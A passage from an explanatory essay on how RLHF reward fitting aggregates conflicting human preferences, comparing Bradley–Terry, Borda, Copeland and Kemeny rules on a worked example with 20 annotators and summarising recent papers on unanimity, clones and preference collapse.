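Dong and colleagues then consider increasingly rich representations, assuming that each one distinguishes everything that a poorer one does. As the representation becomes richer, the average squared difference $e_d$ between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$ never rises. Averaging can remove a cycle in the full preferences only by changing some of its percentages, so cycles also become harder to hide. They use this to derive a lower bound on the weighted frequency of visible cycles, and show that the bound never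 falls as the representation becomes richer.

This result concerns only the minimum frequency of visible cycles, and the actual frequency could go down, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee is also weak for small margins, because it subtracts $3e_d/\delta^2$ from a quantity that cannot exceed 1/4. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the guaranteed minimum can be positive only if the typical error from merging is below about 1.4 points.

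The bounds also require that the reward never predict a larger majority, in either direction, than $\tilde p$ contains. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, since any reward that matches the percentages satisfies it. But when there is a cycle, no reward matches the percentages, and the one with the lowest loss may violate the condition. For the 20 annotators, the condition limits the gap between A and B to 0.20, while the rewards with the lowest loss put them 0.41 apart. Under this limit, the lowest excess loss rises from 0.049 to 0.052, slightly higher than the excess loss from merging B and C.

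### Do richer representations make the fit worse?

Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on synthetic data and three sets of human preferences. For the synthetic data, they simulated several types of annotator, whose preferences combined a common ranking, a cyclic part that differed between types, and noise. Each item had a random binary code. They varied how many of its digits the reward could use, and items that matched on those digits received the same reward.

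The human data were joke ratings from Jester, rankings from the sushi survey, and judgments of AI answers in multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench. The representations came from a pretrained sentence encoder. As they became richer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in every data set, both for explicit rewards and for the rewards implied by DPO. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate representation size.

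The two terms moved in opposite directions, which supports the theory, but the evidence for language models is limited. Only MT-Bench resembles the usual training data, because the other comparisons are between jokes or kinds of sushi, not responses to a prompt. The researchers also estimated pooled preferences from the observed judgments, so for pairs with few judgments, some of the loss in agreement could be sampling noise.

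When representations are nested, a reward model can ignore the extra detail in a richer one and give the same rewards as before. On the same comparisons, the lowest possible total therefore cannot rise as the representation becomes richer, and the agreement cost can increase by at most as much as the embedding loss falls. The table for the 20 annotators follows this pattern. If the total reaches a minimum at an intermediate size and then rises, the rise must come from something other than the tradeoff, such as a fit that stops short of the best rewards or the limit on reward gaps. For DPO, the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so those rewards may not have been the best available at any size.

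A cycle is not by itself a reason for a developer to use a smaller representation. A smaller one may still generalise better from limited data because it overfits less, with or without a cycle. A richer representation makes the conflict easier to see, because it can show that a poor fit comes from disagreement that more detail cannot resolve, rather than from missing detail.

Dong and colleagues also considered repeated training, in which each round fits a reward and then shifts the responses towards those with high rewards. They proved that this process is not guaranteed to reduce either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles. It can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, so that the reward no longer ranks them. Over ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss and the embedding error both rose, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on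 the size of the representation.

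## What the standard fit returns when no reward fits

The standard fit returns a reward for every response even when the comparisons form a cycle. If annotators compare every pair equally often and each response can have any reward, the rewards rank the responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn competitor.

Among the 20 annotators, A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 20% of those with C, so its Borda score is (0.55 + 0.20)/2 = 0.375. B scores (0.45 + 0.60)/2 = 0.525 and C scores (0.40 + 0.80)/2 = 0.60. The fit therefore ranks C first, then B, then A, even though majorities prefer A to B and B to C. Only one of the 20 annotators holds that ranking.

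The score comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. A candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower. C gets 24 points from the 20 annotators, B gets 21 and A gets 15, and dividing by the maximum of 40 gives the scores above.

### Why the fit follows Borda scores

As the reward of a response $y$ rises, the loss per comparison with a competitor $z$ changes at the rate $\sigma(r_y - r_z) - P(y \text{ over } z)$, which is the predicted chance that $y$ wins minus the share it actually wins. At the minimum, these rates add up to zero for each response:

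$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \text{ over } z).$$

The fit therefore predicts every response's total wins correctly, although it may get individual pairs wrong. The right-hand side is the Borda score multiplied by the number of competitors.

We still need to show that a higher score means a higher reward. The difficulty is that no response competes with itself, so each faces a slightly different set of competitors. Counting a comparison of $y$ with itself as a tie removes this difference, and adds one half to both sides because $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. The left-hand side is then $f(r_y)$, where

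$$f(t) = \sum_{z} \sigma(t - r_z)$$

and the sum runs over all the responses. This function is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) credits the Bradley–Terry model to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Halpern and colleagues also trace the equation for total wins to Zermelo, but he and several later writers assumed that the preferences followed the model. Halpern and colleagues credit the version closest to the one above, which holds for any preferences, to *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009). In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved it for RLHF, where the reward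 model has no information about which annotator made a comparison or by what standard.

The proof assumes that the loss is lowest at finite rewards, which is not always true. If a response wins every comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so its best reward is infinite, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states the general condition for a finite solution: however one divides the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small penalty on squared rewards, which guarantees a single finite solution. The penalty adds a term proportional to $r_y$ to the left-hand side, and this term also increases with $r_y$, so the ranking by Borda score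 still holds.

### The fit to the 20 annotators

If we set A's reward to 0, the fit gives B a reward of 0.41 and C a reward of 0.61. The table compares the fit's predictions with the data.

| Pair | Share in the data | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C over A | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Each prediction is 15 percentage points too low. The fit matches each response's total number of wins, so the three errors must be equal. If it predicts too few wins for A over B, it must make up the difference by predicting too many for A over C, which means too few for C over A. The same reasoning applies to the other responses in the cycle. The 80% majority falls to 65% and remains a majority, but the 55% and 60% majorities fall to 40% and 45%, so the fit reverses them.

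In the textbook cycle, where every majority is two thirds, all three responses have a Borda score of 0.5. The fit therefore gives them equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair. It would return the same rewards if every annotator tossed a coin, so equal rewards can mean either that annotators don't care which response the model gives or that their majority preferences form a cycle.

### A Condorcet winner can lose

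The fit can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others three to two, and most annotators rank it first. But all five prefer B to C, which gives B a Borda score of (0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.70, compared with 0.60 for A and 0.20 for C. The fit puts B first and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer it to A, when only 40% do.

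The same happens in the running example when two annotators switch, which removes the cycle and makes the majority order B, C, A. B is then the Condorcet winner, but the fit still puts C first because C's Borda score is 0.60 and B's is only 0.575.

In both cases, the Condorcet winner wins narrowly and a rival wins one comparison by a wide margin. Borda scores depend on the size of each majority, so one large win can outweigh a narrow loss. This cannot happen if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the fit then reproduces every percentage.

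### Which responses people compare

So far, we have assumed that annotators compare every pair equally often. In practice, a developer samples the responses from a language model, which produces some kinds of response far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues' theorem covers this case too. If both responses in a comparison come from the same distribution, a response's Borda score is its average chance of beating a competitor drawn from that distribution, counting a comparison between identical responses as a tie.

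The next table applies this to the 20 annotators, whose rankings stay the same throughout.

| Share of samples that are A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.417 | 0.517 | 0.567 | C, B, A |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.54 | B, C, A |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.51 | 0.505 | 0.45 | A, B, C |

The first row differs from the earlier scores only because it includes the ties. When C makes up 60% of the samples, B overtakes it because B does well against C. When B makes up 80%, A comes first because it does well against B. Each of the three responses can therefore come first without any annotator changing their mind. If the preferences followed Bradley–Terry, the mix of samples would affect how precisely the fit estimated the rewards but not the rewards it converged on.

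Missing comparisons can have an even larger effect. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that in a three-way cycle, the response the fit ranks first depends on which pair is missing from the data. If nobody compares A with C, the fit reproduces the other two percentages exactly and ranks the responses A, B, C. It then predicts that 65% of people prefer A to C, but 20% do. If nobody compares A with B, the ranking is B, C, A, and if nobody compares B with C, it is C, A, B.

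These fits also show why the theorem requires every response to face the same distribution of competitors. When nobody compares A with B, B and C each win 60% of their comparisons, but the fit gives B a reward 0.41 higher than C's. This is because B is compared only with C, while half of C's comparisons are with A, which is easier to beat.

### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well even though its reward can rank a Condorcet winner below another response. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They prove that if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, the fit puts the Condorcet winner in those labels first, if there is one. If the labels form a ranking, the fit returns that ranking.

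This is a special case of the Borda result. With one label per pair, every pooled preference is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the share of competitors it beats. A Condorcet winner among $n$ responses has $n-1$ wins, and every other response has at most $n-2$. If the labels form a ranking, the win counts fall from $n-1$ to 0 in the same order. If the labels on three responses form a cycle, each response has one win, so the rewards are equal.

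A Condorcet winner in such data has won every comparison, so its best-fitting reward is infinite. The theorem therefore needs a way to keep rewards finite, such as the penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use.

The larger limitation is that only one person labels each pair, so the label may differ from the majority's preference. In the group whose majorities rank the responses B, C, A, a different random annotator might label each pair. B then wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.60, or 33%. C wins both of its comparisons 32% of the time and A 9%, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 26% of cases. B, the population's Condorcet winner, is therefore hardly more likely to come first than C. If one random annotator labels all three pairs, B and C each come first 40% of the time and A 20%, because these are the shares of annotators who like each response best.

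Most prompts are less contested than this. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, 84% of annotators would side with the majority on each pair, so a single label would differ from the majority preference 16% of the time. If the disagreement were instead concentrated on pairs with nearly even splits, a single label could differ from the majority preference as much as 27% of the time.

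A reward model also differs from a separate fit to each prompt because it uses the same parameters for all prompts. Suppose it cannot distinguish between a thousand similar prompts with similar response pairs, and each pair has one label. Those labels then affect the fit much as a thousand labels on one pair would, and the pooled preferences lie between 0 and 1 again. To that extent, the reward model again ranks responses by the population's Borda scores.

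The theorem explains why fitting one annotator's ranking returns that ranking. It explains less well why RLHF succeeds with a wider public, because it doesn't connect the labels to the people who gave none. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of labels. They warn that the agreement may disappear if developers start collecting several labels per pair.

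### Majority labels give Copeland's rule

For developers who do have several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice. Splits of 11 to 9 and 20 to 0 in favor of A then both count as one win for A. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do this, treating the minority's votes as noise.

With these labels, a response's Borda score becomes the share of other responses it beats by majority. The fit therefore ranks the responses by Copeland score, the number of majority wins. It always puts a Condorcet winner first, and if the majorities form a ranking, it returns that ranking. In the group with the order B, C, A, the three responses have 2, 1 and 0 wins, so B now comes ahead of C. In the example with five annotators, A comes first. For the original 20 annotators, each response has one majority win, so all three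 rewards are equal.

Majority labels bring the ranking closer to the votes but remove information about how strongly the group prefers one response to another, so the gaps between rewards, which policy training uses, no longer correspond to the sizes of the majorities. When the majorities form a ranking, no finite fit exists, and the gaps depend on the penalty or on when training stops.

The method also needs many labels on pairs that people are almost evenly split on. If 55% of a population prefers A to B, a single label will differ from the majority preference 45% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels lowers that error rate only to 43%, and with 101 labels it is still about 16%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs far more annotators and data than developers usually collect.

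### The case for Borda

Contradicting a majority is not always a mistake. Among the 20 annotators, 8 rank B first and 8 rank C first, but 7 rank B last and only 4 rank C last. A developer choosing one response could reasonably prefer C because fewer people would get the answer they like least. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability. It tends to rank compromises above responses that divide people, although critics object that this can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

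Maskin (2022), in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, defends Borda's rule by arguing that rankings contain clues about how strongly people feel. Suppose 45% of voters rank three candidates x, z, y and the other 55% rank them y, x, z. Most voters put y first, but x wins. Supporters of x place z between x and y, which suggests that they see a large gap between the two, while supporters of y rank x immediately below y. If the 45% instead ranked the candidates x, y, z, y would win, even though nobody's preference between x and y had changed.

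Many theorists would object to that change of winner. Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict and would let the ranking also depend on how many alternatives each person places between x and y. Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies this weaker condition along with a few mild ones, such as treating all voters alike and all candidates alike.

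The argument is weaker for language models than for elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas the number of responses an annotator places between A and B depends on what the developer happened to sample. Near-duplicates of one response, for example, can make a gap look larger than it is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare a response's Borda score with its average utility, which is how much it benefits people on average. They show that the Borda score is the response's average percentile across each annotator's ranking of all the responses. An annotator who would be badly harmed by a response therefore has no more influence on its score than one who merely likes it least. The two measures usually rank responses the same way if annotators' utilities differ from the average only by random amounts that follow the same distribution for every response.

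The fitted reward can rank answers differently from average utility when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from mostly high-income users. Most of these users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the reward gives higher scores to answers that leave that information out. Including it would only slightly inconvenience the majority, but it could determine whether a poorer student can afford college. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, so fitting the same comparisons differently would not reliably solve the problem.

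Their simulation shows how large the difference can be. The options were numbers from 0 to 1, each worth its own value on average. Options below 0.8 were worth the same to everyone, while each option of 0.8 or more was equally likely to be worth twice its value or nothing. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, which are 0.5 both for an option worth 0.9 on average and for one that is always worth 0.4.

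They also studied a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52.4% of cases. The rate was 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. Averaging the two standards would be expected to give an intermediate rate like this, but other ways of pooling them could give a similar result, so it is not a specific test of the Borda theorem.

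Borda's rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Eight of the 20 annotators rank the responses B, C, A. If four of them falsely ranked C last, C's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and A's would rise to 0.475. B, their first choice, would then come first with its unchanged score of 0.525.

### From small gaps to one response

A model's users see responses from the policy, not the rewards themselves. With the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, the best policy is

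$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Since the rewards follow the Borda scores, training multiplies the probability of the response with the highest Borda score by the largest factor.

Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and their rewards are 0, 0.41 and 0.61, as in the standard fit. The table shows the best policy for several values of β, the strength of the penalty.

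| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 26% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 11% | 88% |
| 0.05 | less than 0.001% | 2% | 98% |

At β = 1, the policy produces all three responses regularly. At β = 0.05, it almost always produces C, although the fit predicts that 45% of people prefer B to C and the true figure is 60%. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 100%.

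This amplification can occur without a cycle and even when the reward fits perfectly. If there are only two responses and 60% of people prefer the first, the fitted odds are exactly 1.5 to 1. Xiao and colleagues propose that a model should then produce the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%, so that it does not ignore the minority. With equal reference probabilities, the policy's odds are the fitted odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At β = 1 the policy matches the 60/40 split, but at β = 0.1 its odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and it gives the majority's choice 98% of the time.

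Researchers call this concentration on a few high-reward responses preference collapse. Halpern and colleagues point out that it can happen even when the reward supports a wider range of responses. The formula assumes complete optimisation, and a developer who stops earlier will usually see less collapse. The reference model can also counteract a gap in reward. At β = 0.1, B would remain more likely than C if the reference model produced B more than about eight times as often as C.

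When people's preferences form a cycle, training a policy to favour the winner of one fit can change which response wins the next. After training at β = 0.1, the policy in the table produces C 88% of the time. If the developer then asks the same population to compare new responses sampled from this policy, the Borda scores become 0.59 for B, 0.49 for C and 0.24 for A. A reward fitted to these comparisons would rank B first, even though the previous round trained the model to favour C.

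## Other aggregation rules that still give one reward

Any replacement for the standard fit has to work within Arrow's theorem, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Under the theorem, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more alternatives into one group ranking can meet three conditions at once: the group prefers x to y whenever everybody does, the group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders those two, and no one person's ranking always prevails. The second condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Maskin considers too strict. Rules that give up independence can keep the other two conditions. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) lists Borda's, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules among those that violate independence. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls such impossibility results "suggestive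 but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. The results show that a developer must give up something, but they don't determine which rule to choose.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If each response's reward can be set independently, the standard fit never contradicts a unanimous preference, because a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score and therefore the higher reward. In a reward model, however, the same parameters determine every reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. This is like training only the last layer of a reward model.

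The best-fitting linear reward can provably rank response B above response A even when nobody prefers B to A. This result holds for any loss that can fall below its value at equal rewards and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. These losses include the logistic loss and most common alternatives.

Their construction starts with three responses, D, E and F, and adds a near-copy of each. In the version below, two annotators rank the six responses D, D′, E, E′, F′, F, and a third ranks them F′, F, E′, E, D′, D. The last column gives the rewards that minimise the logistic loss when each annotator compares every pair.

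| Response | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 1 | 0.93 |
| D′ | 1.9, 1 | 0.89 |
| E | 1, 1 | 0.51 |
| E′ | 0.9, 1 | 0.47 |
| F | 0, 0 | 0 |
| F′ | −0.1, 0.05 | −0.04 |

All three annotators prefer F′ to F, but F has the higher reward. The fitted weights are about 0.42 on the first feature and 0.09 on the second. The first weight is positive because D, E and F differ mainly in the first feature and two of the three annotators prefer more of it. F′ has slightly less of that feature than F. F′ would have the higher reward only if the second weight were more than twice the first. The reward gap between E and F would then be at least three times the gap between D and E, although annotators split two to one on both pairs. Ranking F above F′ worsens the fit only slightly by comparison, because their features are so similar that their rewards are almost equal.

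A linear reward with weights of 1 and 3 would have matched every majority here, because it gives the ranking that two of the three annotators hold. The example therefore also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to match the majorities whenever they form a ranking that the reward model can produce.

Fitting the reward to majority labels instead of individual votes gives Copeland's rule when rewards are unconstrained. For linear rewards, it restores majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority. Sometimes the majorities form a ranking that no linear reward can produce, so the rule has to reverse at least one of them. Since it treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% majority, it may reverse a unanimous preference.

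### Filling the ranking from the top

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that uses both the majorities and the unanimous preferences, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (another name for unanimity). It calculates each response's Copeland score, then checks whether any set of weights would rank the highest-scoring response first without reversing a unanimous preference. If none would, it tries the response with the next highest score. After filling first place, the rule keeps that response fixed and fills second place in the same way, continuing to the bottom of the ranking.

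Each check is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Every requirement has the form "the reward of y is at least 1 higher than the reward of z", and solving the programme finds weights that meet all of them, if any exist. Requiring a gap of 1 excludes no ranking, because multiplying all the weights by a large enough number widens every positive gap to at least 1. For $m$ responses, the rule needs at most on the order of $m^2$ programmes.

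Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. They also prove majority consistency, meaning that if more than half of the annotators rank a response first, the rule does too. Finally, they prove winner monotonicity, meaning that the winning response still wins if an annotator moves it up in their ranking. In the example with six responses, the rule returns D, D′, E, E′, F′, F, which puts F′ back above F.

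The proof assumes that each annotator's ranking could come from a linear reward. If the annotators' tastes depend on something missing from the features, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous preferences, and the rule then cannot return a ranking.

The guarantees also do little to constrain the ranking when preferences form a cycle. In the running example, all three responses have the same Copeland score and no pair is unanimous. If the features allow every ranking, the rule's output depends entirely on how it breaks ties, and it could put A first even though A has the lowest Borda score.

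The rule also determines only the order of the rewards, so a developer would need another principle to set the gaps between them, and these gaps affect the trained policy.

### Larger models and more balanced comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that making the reward model more flexible, without changing the loss, is not enough to restore unanimity. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct responses and three annotators for which the best fit violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. They prove that unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters.

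The counterexamples need more responses for larger models. For polynomials of degree $d$, the construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, or 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The theorem therefore shows that every fixed model size fails on some dataset, but not that such failures are common. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the theorem extends to deeper networks and to transformers, which language models use.

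They attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree, large weights increase the loss because each large gap in reward contradicts somebody. The fit therefore puts its limited weight where it reduces the loss most, which favours pairs whose features differ greatly and kinds of difference that occur often in the data. In the example with six responses, the features of D and F are 2.24 apart, while those of F′ and F are only 0.11 apart.

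This suggests balancing the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. They prove that a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the arrows have the same length and cover all directions uniformly, and if at least two annotators have different tastes. The loss must also be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and rising at zero, as the logistic loss is. The guarantee covers all possible responses, including ones nobody compared. If the arrows' lengths vary with direction, unanimity can fail even when the directions are uniform.

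A developer can rescale each arrow to the same length before calculating the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest evening out the directions by giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collecting more of them. Their proof does not cover this reweighting, because the proof requires perfectly uniform coverage, which no finite dataset has.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfect coverage, but it may not be desirable here. Suppose 51% of annotators share one taste and 49% share another. Majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first taste completely, and to switch completely to the second if 2% change sides. A developer may prefer a reward that moves gradually between the two as the split changes.

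Unanimity may matter more when the judges are principles instead of people. Hollender and Kraiczy consider a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, with each principle acting as one annotator. Three principles will often all prefer the same response in a pair, which a thousand people seldom do. A reward that violated unanimity would then favour a response that is worse on all three principles.

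### Removing majorities to break cycles

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption that a linear reward can produce each annotator's ranking. They add a correction $\varepsilon_y$, which they call slack, to the reward of each response:

$$r_y = \theta \cdot x_y + \varepsilon_y,$$

where $x_y$ is the response's list of features and $\theta$ contains the weights. With enough slack, the rewards can produce any ranking, so the method looks for the smallest total slack that works.

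The method first draws a graph with an edge pointing from the winner to the loser of each majority comparison. If the graph contains cycles, the method removes enough edges to break them all, but never removes a unanimous preference. A single linear programme then minimises the total correction needed for the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a fixed margin on every remaining edge. The weights must stay between −1 and 1 because larger weights could meet the margins without any correction.

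Finding the smallest set of edges to remove can be difficult, so Nasipuri and colleagues suggest a shortcut. For each response, they add up the sizes of the majorities against it, then order the responses from lowest total to highest and remove every edge that contradicts this order. In the running example, each response loses to one other, B with 55% against it, C with 60% and A with 80%. The order is therefore B, C, A, and the method removes only the edge for A's 11-to-9 majority over B.

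Nasipuri and colleagues prove that their rewards satisfy four conditions. The table shows what each requires and how it applies to the 20 annotators.

| Condition | Requirement | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers y to z, y has the higher reward | No pair is unanimous |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities form a ranking, the rewards follow it | The majorities form a cycle |
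| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner has the highest reward | There is no Condorcet winner |
| Majority consistency | A response that more than half rank first has the highest reward | B and C have 8 first places each and A has 4 |

None of the four conditions applies to this example, so any rewards would satisfy them, including rewards that put A first. The choice of which edges to remove preserves the larger majorities, but the method may remove any suitable set. Removing the 16-to-4 majority for C over A would also have broken the cycle.

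A larger set of responses can contain a cycle in one place and clear majorities elsewhere. In such cases, edge removal improves on the simpler option of dropping every majority constraint whenever a cycle appears. For example, if a Condorcet winner beats three responses that form a cycle among themselves, edge removal keeps the winner first, while the simpler option guarantees only the unanimous preferences.

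The guarantees cover the reward with slack, and slack exists only for responses in the data. For a new response, the developer has only the linear part, which can misorder many pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one annotator, four responses and one feature, in which minimising the slack gives a weight that misorders four of the six pairs, while the opposite sign would misorder only two. They therefore add a second programme that also penalises the linear part's mistakes, with a setting for the size of the penalty.

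They tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a question. Across samples of 500 questions, the linear part reversed 1.4% of the preferences that remained after edge removal, compared with 17.5% for a linear reward fitted with Bradley–Terry. For unanimous preferences, the figures were 0.4% and 2.2%. The test held back no comparisons from the fit, so it doesn't show which reward would judge new responses better. It also favours the new method, which is fitted to the direction of each majority, whereas Bradley–Terry is fitted to the percentages.

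Nasipuri and colleagues also found that the proof by Ge and colleagues gives an incorrect set of weights. The error is easy to correct and does not affect the theorem. The weights of 1 and 3 used above are one choice that works.

### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda score averages over competitors, so it depends on how many versions of each competitor are in the data. Suppose the developer has one copy each of A, B and C, then samples two paraphrases of C, and annotators treat all three versions of C alike. C's versions now make up 60% of the responses. As shown earlier, B overtakes C, although the paraphrases add no information about what people want.

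Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a property that rules this out. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one gives the two responses rewards within $\delta$ of each other and changes no existing reward by more than $\delta$. The definition assumes that the observed percentages match those of the population, so there is no sampling error. They prove that the standard fit is not robust in this sense.

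Their remedy is to give each response $y$ a weight $w_y$, equal to the share of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. If the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and fourth share the remaining 0.42.

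The weighted loss multiplies the loss for each pair by both responses' weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\sum_{y,z} w_y\, w_z\, P(y \text{ over } z)\, \log \sigma(r_y - r_z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w_y\, r_y^2.$$

The last term is a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite. Procaccia and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is robust to approximate clones, provided each annotator's own reward changes at a limited rate across the space. The fitted rewards rank responses by a weighted Borda score, in which each competitor counts in proportion to its weight. If A, B and C represent equal regions and the three versions of C share C's region, the scores are the same as with one copy of each response, and C again ranks first.

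To illustrate the problem, they had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave the highest rewards to descriptions about romance, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, it favoured descriptions about art. Under the weighted fit, each topic's reward was about the same with and without the near-duplicates. The researchers designed this case to show the effect and do not claim to know how often it occurs in real data.

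The theorem depends on a similarity measure that matches people's judgments. Two recipes that differ only in oven temperature may lie close together in the space even though one burns the food. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method replaces finding duplicates with deciding which responses count as close.

When the majorities form a cycle, this decision can also determine the winner. The weighted fit treats shares of the space as shares of the samples. If B represents 80% of the space and A and C represent 10% each, the fit ranks A first. Duplicate responses no longer affect the ranking, but the fit still resolves the cycle by Borda scores.

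### The ranking with the fewest disagreements

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Three responses can be ranked in only six ways, so we can check them all. The 20 annotators made 60 comparisons.

| Ranking | Comparisons contradicted | Majorities overruled |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 23 | A over B (11 to 9) |
| C, A, B | 25 | B over C (12 to 8) |
| C, B, A | 27 | A over B (11 to 9), B over C (12 to 8) |
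| A, B, C | 33 | C over A (16 to 4) |
| B, A, C | 35 | A over B (11 to 9), C over A (16 to 4) |
| A, C, B | 37 | B over C (12 to 8), C over A (16 to 4) |

Kemeny's rule returns B, C, A, which overrules only the narrowest majority. The standard fit returns C, B, A, which overrules two majorities. Zhang and Chen's maximum score estimator, described earlier, has the same objective as Kemeny's rule, but they treat the result as an estimate of one correct order. Kemeny's rule also makes sense as a compromise between people who want different things.

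If the majorities form a ranking, Kemeny's rule returns that ranking, and it always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. In a cycle, the result can depend on very few votes. For example, if one of the eight annotators who rank B, C, A had put C above B, the majority for B over C would have been 11 to 9, and the rankings B, C, A and C, A, B would have tied.

The main difficulty is computation. Ten responses can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and 20 in more than $10^{18}$. Some methods are faster than checking every ranking, but *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) still describes the computation as "prohibitively expensive" when there are many alternatives. This matters less for a single prompt, because developers usually collect only a handful of responses. *RRC* (2026) proposes using Kemeny's rule in this way to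 turn an AI judge's inconsistent verdicts into a ranking, weighting each preference by the number of votes for it.

A reward model must also score new responses, so ranking each prompt's existing responses separately is not enough. Gradient descent can't train the model directly on the number of comparisons it contradicts, because that number changes only when two responses swap places. A small change in the parameters usually leaves the number unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero.

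### Smoothing the count

Lanctot and colleagues replace the count with a smooth curve. In Soft Condorcet Optimization, each comparison adds

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_{\text{lost}} - r_{\text{won}}}{\tau}\right)$$

to the loss, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how gradual the curve is. If the winner's reward is well ahead, the comparison adds almost 0, and if it is well behind, it adds almost 1. The logistic loss has no such ceiling. With $\tau = 1$, a winner that trails by 10 adds 10 to the logistic loss and one that trails by 20 adds 20, but both add about 1 to the smoothed count.

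For the 20 annotators, the loss simplifies to

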